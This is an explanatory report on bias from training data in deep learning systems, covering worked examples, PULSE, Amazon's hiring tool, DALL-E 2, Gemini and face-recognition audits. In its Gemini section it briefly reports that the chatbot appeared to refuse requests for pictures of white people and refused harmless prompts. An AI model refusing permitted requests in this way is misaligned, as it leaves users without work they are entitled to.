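# Bias from training data in deep learning systems: documented cases, and where and by whom it should be corrected

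## How a skew in training data reaches a system's output

Deep learning software learns its behaviour from examples, by adjusting the numbers (parameters) in a large network, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Face recognition, speech-to-text, the reading of medical scans and the language models behind chatbots all use deep learning. The examples (images, text or recordings, with any labels people have attached) make up the training data. Some groups of people hardly appear in this data, some labels are less accurate for one group than for another, and some records accurately describe a world that was already unequal. Bias from training data is the unequal treatment of groups that results when a system learns from data with these skews. People disagree about how much of the unequal treatment in real systems comes from training data, and about who should correct it and at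 what point.

### What training minimises

During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the recorded answer and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. It then uses the gradient to shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples. This approach, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation, reduces the average loss across the whole training set. Every example counts equally in that average, so a group's influence on the finished model depends on how many examples it supplies.

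In a hypothetical set of 1,000 people, 900 are from group A and 100 are from group B. The model can end up with either a lopsided rule, which gets 2% of A and 20% of B wrong, or an even rule, which gets 5% of each wrong.

| | Errors with 900 A, 100 B | Errors with 500 A, 500 B |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided rule | 18 + 20 = 38 | 10 + 100 = 110 |
| Even rule | 45 + 5 = 50 | 25 + 25 = 50 |

With 900 examples from A and 100 from B, the lopsided rule makes fewer errors overall, so minimising the average error selects it, even though members of B are then ten times as likely as members of A to get a wrong result. With 500 examples from each group, the other rule is selected. At these error rates, the selection changes when B supplies one example in six.

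Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *BRIDGE the Gap* that the average loss is the sum of each group's average loss multiplied by that group's share of the examples. The gradient splits up in the same way, so each group influences the parameter updates in proportion to its share. They studied the automatic marking of short answers from the California Science Test. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. The team trained a small language model on deliberately little data to reproduce the human marks on five questions. On all five, the gap between these pupils and the others in the share receiving the top mark was 3.4% to 9.0% wider in the model's marking than in the human marking. The effect is modest, but the model increased the existing inequality rather than just reproducing it, which researchers call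 bias amplification.

The disadvantage can also reinforce itself. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes on minority accents. Frustrated speakers stop using it, so the next round of training data contains fewer of them. In a simulation, two groups of 1,000 users were equally well served at first, but random fluctuations started a similar decline, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from one of the groups. The simulation assumes that users leave in proportion to the errors they encounter, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

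### When one model can fit everyone

The 900/100 example allows only two rules. A more flexible model may be able to learn a better one, such as a rule that errs on 2% of A and 2% of B. That rule makes 20 errors under either mix, fewer than either of the other two, so minimizing the average error no longer requires sacrificing B.

Large networks are often flexible enough to fit every group's training examples without trading one group's accuracy for another's. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. The network classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs correctly in every group. On new photographs it was right 94.8% of the time overall but only 41.1% of the time on its worst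 group. Scarcity still caused errors, because the network could fit the few examples without learning anything from them that carried over to new faces. When the team restrained the network so that it could no longer fit every training photograph, the trade-off in the worked example returned. Accuracy on the worst group's *training* photographs fell to 40.4%, while the average stayed at 95.7%.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models have smaller gaps between groups. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models on matched computing budgets, tracked gaps between kinds of text such as English dialects, and concluded that scale does not close every gap. For models that answer questions about images, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports accuracy gaps between groups on the same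 celebrity photographs. As model size increased, the gap in the LLaVA-1.6 family grew from about 6 percentage points to 13 and then 21. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from about 14 points to 2 and then rose to 4.

### Three kinds of skew, and what more data does to them

Representation skew means that some groups are rarer in the training data than among the people the system will be used on. A standard example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures used to train many vision systems. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) reports that about 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. It also reports that a classifier trained on ImageNet was markedly worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. A group can also be small in the data without representation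 skew. If B is a tenth of the population, a perfectly drawn sample is still split 900/100.

Historical skew occurs when data accurately records an unequal world. For example, word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from which words appear near each other, place "nurse" close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. Embeddings built from a given decade's text reflect the associations of that decade.

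Label skew arises when the labels in the training data are biased or less accurate for some groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers used healthcare costs as a proxy for need, so the algorithm favoured white patients over Black patients.

The usual first suggestion is to gather more data, and two hypothetical cases from Suresh and Guttag show when this works. In the first, a medical researcher finds that a model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, adds records of women who had heart attacks, and retrains the model, which improves. In the second, a colleague's model rates job applicants from their CVs after training on scores from human assessors, and it marks women down. The colleague also adds many more women, but nothing changes because the same assessors scored the new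 CVs. If assessors underrate one qualified woman in five, the proportion is the same in 100,000 CVs as in 1,000, and the larger set only lets the model learn the skew more exactly. The best-known real system of this general sort is the hiring tool that Amazon built and abandoned. More data likewise doesn't remove a skew that reflects real inequality in the world.

Even representation skew needs the right sort of extra data. If the 900/100 sample is ten times larger, the two rules make 380 and 500 errors, so the lopsided rule still makes fewer. A flexible model may gain something from seeing 1,000 members of B instead of 100, but the dependable fix is to add people specifically from the underrepresented group. A larger dataset can even coincide with worse results. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compares two models that match pictures to text, one trained on 400 million image–text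 pairs from the web and the other on 2 billion. When the models chose from a set of labels that included "human being" and "criminal", the first ranked "criminal" highest for 21.2% of Black women's faces and the second for 41.3%. The comparison cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between the two datasets, but it does rule out the idea that more data removes stereotypes by itself.

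Historical and label skew need other remedies. Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers can counter historical skew by over- or under-sampling, so that the dataset no longer mirrors the world. To correct label skew, developers have to change how they measure the answer the system is trained to predict.

### Error gaps and stereotyped output

Biased output comes in two forms that need different tests. An error gap is a difference between groups in how often a system is wrong, so measuring it requires a right answer, such as whether a patient had a heart attack. Stereotyped output is text, images or rankings that tie a group to a trait or role more than some chosen standard allows. One generated picture of a male doctor is not an error, but a thousand pictures of doctors, nearly all men, may be biased depending on whether the standard is equal shares of men and women, the actual make-up of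 the medical profession, or something else.

Stereotyped output can follow the training data closely. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of about 200 million depictions of people in a web dataset of captioned images. They then counted how often men and women appeared alongside particular terms in the captions. A linear fit to those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on such data: CLIP, which matches images to text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. This correlation across terms is strong, but it leaves about a third of the bias unexplained.

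How much stereotyping a test finds also depends on how the tester asks the question. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), most language models showed almost no gap between groups when they assessed one group at a time. When the models had to compare groups directly, gaps appeared, and they were wider in larger models. The paper's proposed explanation is that larger models can absorb more of their training data, including its stereotypes.

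Skewed labels can completely hide a gap in error rates between groups. If the assessors who underrated women also scored the test set, a model that copies their scores exactly will look perfectly accurate for both sexes. Baumann argues similarly that where police are less likely to catch reoffenders from some groups, the records of reoffending are wrong, and predicting those records more accurately does not make the system fairer.

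### False positives, false negatives and thresholds

When a system gives yes-or-no answers, a false positive is a yes that should have been a no, and a false negative is a no that should have been a yes. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, a false positive is a recommended loan that the borrower fails to repay, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. Lenders tend to worry about false positives and applicants about false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly labels positive, which in this example is the share of would-be defaulters it approves. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses.

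Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody picks the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. If a lender raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, it makes fewer bad loans and refuses more good applicants, even though the model hasn't changed. A single threshold can also affect groups differently. Suppose the model has seen few borrowers from group B and gives even the reliable ones scores of around 0.7. At the new threshold, the lender refuses them but still lends to reliable borrowers from group A, who score near 0.9. This may barely affect overall accuracy.

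The widened gap in the marking of science answers can be explained in the same terms. Wang and colleagues show that the widening equals the sum of two differences: how much more often the model gives undeserved top marks to fluent English speakers than to learners, and how much more often it withholds deserved top marks from learners than from fluent speakers. Mathematical results on fairness limit which such rates can be equal between groups at the same time.

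### Causes that lie outside the data

Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm. Only three correspond to the skews above, and one of these, "measurement bias", is slightly broader than label skew because it also covers badly measured inputs. The other four come from choices people make about the model, its tests and its use.

Aggregation bias comes from applying one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. Researchers who studied the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret them, and found that words a general-purpose tool would classify as aggressive were sometimes lyrics by a local rapper. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyzes the problem mathematically for a single linear model fit to two groups whose true patterns differ. The minority's error contains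 a term that exists only because the two groups share a model, and this is the only part of the error that depends on the majority's share of the data.

Learning bias comes from the training method. Developers sometimes prune a network to make it smaller, or add privacy protections that limit how much it can reveal about any one example, and both steps tend to reduce accuracy most where examples are rare. The training objective also matters. In the hair-colour experiment, Sagawa and colleagues kept the photographs and the restrained network but minimised the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. Accuracy on that group's new photographs rose from 37.8% to 86.7%, while overall accuracy fell by about two points. Because the data stayed the same, it is hard to call it the sole cause of the original failure. For language models, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered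 Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that data may not even be the principal cause of the uneven gains from scale.

Evaluation bias arises when testing misses a system's faults. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so a system could score well on both without its developer noticing the failures that the Gender Shades audit later exposed. Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something other than its purpose, as when courts consult a score designed to predict reoffending when deciding the length of a sentence. An audit tests a finished system on known inputs, and it usually cannot distinguish these causes because the auditor rarely has access to the training data.

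### Where a correction can go

Data-stage mitigation changes what developers collect, label, filter or include before training. Training-stage mitigation leaves the collected data as it is and changes the objective or the weight given to each example. It also includes post-training, which shapes a language model's behaviour after pre-training, a much larger phase that uses broad data. Post-training uses new examples, so it could be classed as data-stage mitigation, but it counts as training-stage here because the pre-training data does not change. Deployment-stage mitigation changes thresholds, prompts, filters, human review or permitted uses once the model is finished.

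In the 900/100 example, developers could make a correction at any of these points. They could collect data on 800 more people from B, after which the lopsided rule would make 198 errors and the even rule 90. They could keep the original sample and count each error on B nine times, which gives the same totals. Or they could keep the lopsided rule and send doubtful cases from B to a human reviewer. Although the first two options give the same totals, they are not interchangeable, because 800 new people add information that repeating the first 100 does not. When Wang and colleagues duplicated their scarce top-scoring answers, the gap narrowed little or widened on most of the questions.

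The technical literature divides methods into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, which differ slightly from the stages defined above. Hashky and Ragan (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, examined 100 papers on reducing bias, of which 72 proposed an algorithmic method. They counted 19 papers under pre-processing, 48 under in-processing and 11 under post-processing, with some overlap. They place reweighting under pre-processing, whereas the definitions above place it in the training stage. Post-processing, which is unrelated to post-training, usually means adjusting a model's outputs or decision rule. It is narrower than deployment-stage mitigation, which also includes limits on who may use the system and for what.

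Which of these corrections someone can make often depends on their access to the model. In-processing requires the ability to alter the model's training, as Hashky and Ragan note, while post-processing can be done without access to the model's internals. A hospital or police force that buys a finished system can therefore change a decision threshold or add a reviewer, but only the developer can change the training data.

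## Public incidents and the dispute over their cause

Google Photos labels users' pictures by content so that they can search them by word. In 2015, within a couple of months of the app's release, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google trained and ran the app itself, so it could have corrected the problem at any stage. It apologised and stopped the app from applying that label to anything, a deployment-stage mitigation that did not improve the model's ability to tell people from apes.

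The block was still in place eight years later. For *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), New York Times reporters searched a collection of 44 images. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but not the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Google's spokesman said the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told the newspaper that the training images included too few photographs of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before launch. A shortage of such photographs would explain why the errors affected Black users, but the evidence for it is the recollection of two unnamed people. Researchers could test the explanation directly by retraining the model with more photographs of Black people and seeing whether the mislabelling stopped.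 Google says it has diversified its image datasets since then, but the block prevents outsiders from seeing whether that worked. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could by then distinguish primates from people but didn't want to risk another mistake.

Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and later co-founded its Ethical AI group, supported removing the label because people rarely need to find a gorilla and a single wrong label can do great damage. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the same decision as an example of a company disabling a feature instead of finding the root cause. They write that the app still cannot recognise gorillas, but their evidence is the 2023 test. Collecting better data has also caused problems. In 2019 Google tried to include more people with dark skin in the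 data for a face-recognition feature on Android phones, and its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for the scans.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which its team began building in 2014, never became a product. It gave job applicants between one and five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the work. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. The report uses the terms machine learning and artificial intelligence but does not specify whether the system was a deep network, so it is better evidence about skewed hiring data than about deep learning.

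By 2015 Amazon's team knew that its recruiting tool's ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models had learned from CVs submitted over ten years, mostly by men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). According to Goodman's *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's rugby team", and favoured verbs that men tend to use, such as "executed" and "captured".

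The usual explanation, that the CVs were mostly men's, could describe two different problems. If the models scored applicants by their resemblance to past applicants, the shortage of women could have been enough to make them penalise the word "women's". If they learned from which applicants Amazon had hired or rated highly, those decisions could have had the same effect, and more women's CVs would not have helped, as in Suresh and Guttag's example of the biased assessors. The public accounts don't establish what the models were trained to predict, so the cause could be either representation skew or label skew.

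Amazon edited the tool to treat the offending terms as neutral. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways. That worry was reasonable, as the verbs show, because a model that can no longer use "women's" can still use any word that men and women choose at different rates. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), another version of the Reuters story, reports that the tool was also returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down.

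### PULSE and the blurred photograph of Barack Obama

The longest public argument about cause concerned PULSE, a program built at Duke University that turns a small, blurry picture of a face into a sharp one (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020). Its creators later added documentation that describes the program's intended use with faces as purely an art project.

PULSE uses StyleGAN, an image generator from the chip company Nvidia that converts lists of numbers into realistic faces of people who do not exist. Nvidia had trained StyleGAN on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. PULSE does no training. It starts from random numbers, has StyleGAN generate a face, shrinks that face to the size of the blurry input and measures how the two differ. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference and repeats the process for 100 steps. Many different faces can match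 the same input. At the greatest enlargement in the paper, each pixel of the input becomes 4,096 pixels of the output, so the program invents nearly all the detail.

In June 2020 a Twitter user ran a blurred photograph of Barack Obama through PULSE, a model that generates sharp faces from low-resolution images, and posted the result, which showed a white man. The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020) reported that Robert Ness, a machine learning scientist, also got white-looking faces when he ran the code on photographs of himself and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

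The next day Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said StyleGAN had learned from mainly white faces, and that if the same system were trained on a dataset from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." The Gradient compiled the exchange, in which she also told LeCun to listen to people from marginalised communities and pointed him to a tutorial she had just given on the subject.

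LeCun answered with a thread of 17 tweets. He said he had not meant that data was the only cause of bias in general, and listed five causes, namely the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and how people deploy the system. But he said that in PULSE's case the bias clearly came from the data. He also argued that data had become the main source of bias in most modern systems, because deep networks learn their own features, whereas earlier systems relied on features that engineers designed by hand. He closed by asking for a rational rather than emotional discussion. Gebru declined to continue. Many researchers criticised him for lecturing an expert on her own subject and policing her tone, while others defended him as arguing in good faith.

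Some of the replies disputed the causal claim. The researcher Maxim Raginsky objected that what a system learns depends on the interaction of data, architecture, training algorithm and loss. El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that even if developers trained the system on the whole American population, minimising the average error would make almost everyone look white. LeCun preferred to equalise how often each category appears during training, but another participant pointed out that this was also an algorithmic choice. Under the definitions used here, LeCun's remedy is training-stage mitigation if the developers only resample the photographs they already have.

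Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, ran a different search on the same StyleGAN model and the same blurred image of Obama. He started from different random points and got more varied faces, including more non-white ones. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), he suggested that PULSE's method of selecting faces was to blame. If the generator could produce such faces, its training data had not made them impossible.

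### Testing the explanations

Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper and tested several explanations. Enlarging and shrinking the region of StyleGAN's latent space that PULSE searches did not seem to have an effect. They also tried many random starting points, much as Klingemann had, and reported no apparent effect. This conflicts with Klingemann's result, but the evidence for both findings is weak because Klingemann showed a handful of faces from one photograph and the paper gives no figures for its restarts. Menon and colleagues concluded that the generator itself was the likely source of the bias, citing an analysis by Salminen and colleagues that found 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces looked white and 10.1% looked Black.

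In their other test, Menon and colleagues gave PULSE photographs from FairFace, a collection balanced by race, gender and age, using 100 per group and five runs on each. They recorded how often PULSE found any face that matched the blurry input when shrunk. The rate was 79.2% for Black faces, 83.4% for white faces and 90.2% for Latino faces. A white face generated from a Black man's photograph would count as a success, so these figures don't measure whether PULSE preserved anyone's race. The test has been widely misunderstood. *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a news summary, wrongly reports both that the Duke team trained the system on a more diverse dataset and that its accuracy "with respect to race" then ranged from 79% to 90%.

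Later work supports LeCun on what the generator learned. For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues had people label 1,000 photographs from FFHQ and found that 69% appeared white and 4% Black. They then trained a later version of StyleGAN on three sets of faces that were 20%, 50% and 80% Black, with the rest white. Each generator produced a mix close to that of its training set. But a common setting called truncation, which makes generated faces more realistic by keeping them closer to the average face, changed the mix even when the data stayed the same. With strong truncation, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ generator fell from 4% to zero.

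The search can also exaggerate a skew. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, using cats and dogs as an example. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs and the rest are cats, and that a blurry picture is twice as likely to have come from any given cat as from any given dog. The odds that it shows a dog are then 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 2, or two to one, so a program that always picks the more probable animal will output a dog. If no picture is clearer than this one, the program will never output a cat, even though 20% of the animals are cats. If there were equal numbers of cats and dogs, it would output a cat for the same picture.

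Jalal and colleagues tested PULSE with generators they had trained on such mixtures. When 80% of the training pictures showed dogs, PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs and only 10 of 500 dogs into cats, starting from pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. When 80% showed cats, it got 123 of 125 dogs and 1 of 500 cats wrong. LeCun had predicted much the same reversal for a dataset from Senegal. The team then changed only the reconstruction method, to posterior sampling, which picks at random in proportion to probability instead of seeking a single best answer. In the example, it would output a cat a third of the time. With the mostly-dog generator, it got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong. These counts are similar, but they represent 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs.

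The experiment that people wrongly attributed to the Duke team was done on human faces four years after the Obama picture. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024), Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues trained PULSE's generator and four rival methods twice, first on FairFace, which has about 87,000 photographs spread almost evenly over seven racial categories, and then on a subset of about 20,000, more than 80% of them of white people, that copied the mix in a widely used collection of celebrity photographs. They tested every method on 1,400 new faces, 200 from each category, and used a classifier to judge whether the race had changed. The table gives their score for how unevenly the mistakes fell across the categories, where zero is perfectly even.

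| Method | Trained on mostly white faces | Trained on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DDRM (builds the image by removing noise in steps) | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Balancing the data cut PULSE's score by about two thirds. Switching from PULSE to posterior sampling on the skewed data reduced it more, although posterior sampling tends to produce blurrier faces. DDRM's score depended almost entirely on the choice of data. The balanced set was also about four times larger, so the comparison between columns does not fully isolate the effect of balancing. Even so, LeCun was right that the data mattered a great deal, and his critics were right that the same data can produce very different results in different systems.

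PULSE's outputs were also strongly skewed after the training data was balanced. The team averaged many faces and shrank the results to 4 by 4 pixels, so that they carried no information about race. PULSE turned almost all of these images into white faces when it was trained on mostly white faces. After training on balanced data, it produced no white faces, and the classifier labelled almost all of its outputs Southeast Asian or Latino. Across the ordinary test photographs, balanced training reduced the share of faces whose apparent race changed only from 65% to 59%.

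### Who was responsible for PULSE

None of these measurements could have settled the dispute between LeCun and Gebru, because much of it was about responsibility. Even if the photographs had caused the whole problem, somebody would still have chosen them, somebody else would have built on the resulting model, and a third group would have released the program without noticing what it did to Black faces.

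LeCun had written that bias has far worse consequences in a deployed product than in an academic paper, and that engineers needed to take care more than researchers did. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The Verge that failing to test for the problem was astonishing negligence. She also said that research sets the norms for what engineers later deploy. LeCun responded that he had never denied that research helps set norms. Charles Isbell, another computer scientist in the exchange, objected that blaming data takes responsibility away from an algorithm's designer, who should examine the assumptions built into it.

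Menon and Damian, members of the Duke team who were undergraduates when they did the work, told The Register that they had used Nvidia's ready-made StyleGAN model because it gave the best results. They tested it on the standard collection of celebrity faces, about 90% of which were white, so the test did not reveal the fault. Suresh and Guttag call this evaluation bias. Damian said that a test set with more people of colour would have revealed the problem. The team could have used such a test set on its own, without new training data, whereas replacing StyleGAN's training data would have required Nvidia's help or a new generator.

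Gebru wanted more than a better test set. According to VentureBeat, in the tutorial she had recommended to LeCun, she argued that fairness concerns society as well as datasets and mathematics, and she asked the field to consider how people use its technology to marginalise others. The researcher Vidushi Marda similarly wrote that people should respond to the white faces by reconsidering the institutions that build and deploy such systems, rather than by calling for more diverse datasets or better accuracy. Both objections concern who should have power over a technology, so they would still apply to a version of PULSE that reproduced every face correctly.

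### Corrections in DALL-E 2 and Gemini

By 2022 companies were correcting image generators before the public had full access to them. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique for DALL-E 2, its system for creating pictures from written prompts. When a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", the technique was meant to make the pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population rather than the actual make-up of the fire service. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" and did not explain how it worked. Biderman and colleagues, citing 2022 accounts by Baio and by Offert and Phan, report that it secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. A request for a CEO, which had mostly produced white men, could then reach the model as a request for a female CEO.

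Adding the hidden words is a deployment-stage mitigation that leaves the model's associations unchanged. OpenAI found that filtering the training data sometimes led to fewer pictures of women, so the data contributed to the problem in at least one measured way. As evidence that the hidden words worked, the company reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but it gave no starting figure. The claim would fit a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

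Biderman and colleagues call the resulting diversity superficial. They also cite 2025 work by Mickel and colleagues to argue more broadly that biases in how models represent people persist despite extensive efforts to correct how often each group appears. The hidden words may still satisfy a user who only wants varied pictures of firefighters. The technique's weakness is that it has to recognise when variety is appropriate, and a prompt can imply someone's race or sex without naming either.

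Google had trouble with this judgement in February 2024, three weeks after it gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to create pictures of people. Users received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" and that Google suspended the feature. The complaints were partly political, but the pictures of soldiers were also historically inaccurate. A request for a typical soldier of Nazi Germany comes close to having a right answer, unlike a request for a doctor.

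Google blamed its own correction for the errors. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan did not specify whether the tuning altered the model, which would make it training-stage mitigation, or only the instructions sent to it. The suspension was a deployment-stage measure that stopped Gemini from generating any people while Google worked on a new version.

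On this account, the training data did not directly cause the false pictures, and an uncorrected generator might well have drawn the soldiers accurately. Correcting the data instead would not necessarily have been safer, because a generator trained on pictures rebalanced without regard to setting could also learn to draw Vikings of every race.

### How often, and why

The AI Incident Database's *Image Upscaling Algorithm PULSE Allegedly Produced Facial Images with Caucasian Features* records that the program reportedly produced white faces more often and that experts disagreed about the source of the bias. An incident report can usually establish that a system did something harmful or wrong on a particular occasion, but it rarely includes how many times the system did not. Mitchell told The New York Times that when billions of people use a service, even a fault that affects one user in a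 billion will come to light. A screenshot doesn't show whether a fault is that rare or happens once in ten attempts.

Incidents can also go unreported. The New York Times learned from a former employee that Google's Nest home-security camera had mistaken some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that Google fixed the problem before release. Amazon's tool became known because five people talked to a reporter. The number of public incidents therefore depends on whether people notice failures and are willing to describe them, as well as on how often systems fail.

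The public seldom has the access needed to find the cause. In the four cases other than PULSE, Google, Amazon and OpenAI controlled the models and training data, so outsiders had to rely on the companies' explanations and on what employees and users disclosed. PULSE's code and the photographs used to train its generator were public, so other researchers could change the data and the search separately and measure the results.

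## Audits of face recognition

Unlike a screenshot, an audit can provide an error rate. Auditors of face software have measured performance on two different tasks, and people often cite results on one as evidence about the other.

A gender classifier labels the person in one photograph, usually as "male" or "female", so its mistakes misgender people. Face recognition compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. A neural network trained on photographs labelled by identity turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software scores how similar the two lists are. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system reports a match. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

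The harm from an error depends on how the system is used. When a phone checks its owner's face, a false negative means the owner has to try again, while a false positive lets a stranger unlock the phone. When a police force or a shop searches for one face in a gallery of many people, a false positive can lead to an accusation against the wrong person.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms for the government. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, three of its researchers, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), complained that critics of face recognition kept citing two studies of gender classifiers that had not tested recognition. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) write about US immigration agents who scan faces with a phone app. They still cite Gender Shades, an audit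 of gender classifiers, for the claim that face recognition has been less accurate on darker skin. NIST's results would have been better evidence, at least for false positives.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The two common benchmarks contained few dark-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test for *Gender Shades* (2018). They used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by sex and by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin into six types, and counted the three darkest types as "darker".

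"Gender Shades" (2018) tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++, on a set of portraits. All three made the most errors on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7% (IBM). The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8% (Face++). Within a single product, the gap between the two groups ranged from about 21 to 34 percentage points.

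Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions of their systems, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* in 2019.

| Product | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The follow-up audit also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast with the companies in the first audit suggests that public criticism prompted those companies' repairs. But Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results for comparison, so the follow-up can't show how fast companies were improving without such criticism. Amazon objected that the audit had tested gender classification and not face recognition, which was true but did not explain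 the errors.

Neither audit could examine the companies' training data. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded its training and test data and improved the classifier. This is consistent with the training data having caused the gap, but because Microsoft changed the data and the classifier together, outsiders cannot tell how much the new data contributed. Buolamwini and Gebru tested one other explanation, that the photographs of darker-skinned people were of lower quality. They analyzed only the South African portraits, which came from one parliament and covered a wide range of skin types, and the gap remained.

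### NIST's measurements of matching

For its 2019 study, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US police mugshots, portraits from visa and immigration applications, and pictures of travellers at the border. The mugshots came with a recorded race, but for the other photographs NIST used country of birth and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

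Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the application portraits, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Most algorithms also produced two to five times as many false positives for women as for men, and more for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

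Earlier academic studies had often missed the false positive gap because researchers chose a separate threshold for each group to make false positives equal, then compared the false negatives. Real systems generally use one threshold for everybody because they cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph, and the gap appears when the threshold is the same for all groups.

The industry replied that the false match rates are tiny. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm that falsely matched Black women ten times as often as white men, but at a rate of only 0.1%. It adds that the worst algorithms in NIST's tests are often early prototypes that shops and police forces are unlikely to buy. The point about prototypes is fair. The low rate is acceptable for unlocking a phone, but a search compares one face with everyone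 in the gallery. At 0.1% per comparison, searching a gallery of 1,000 similar people would produce one false match on average. An operator would set a stricter threshold for such a search, but would then miss more of the people it was looking for.

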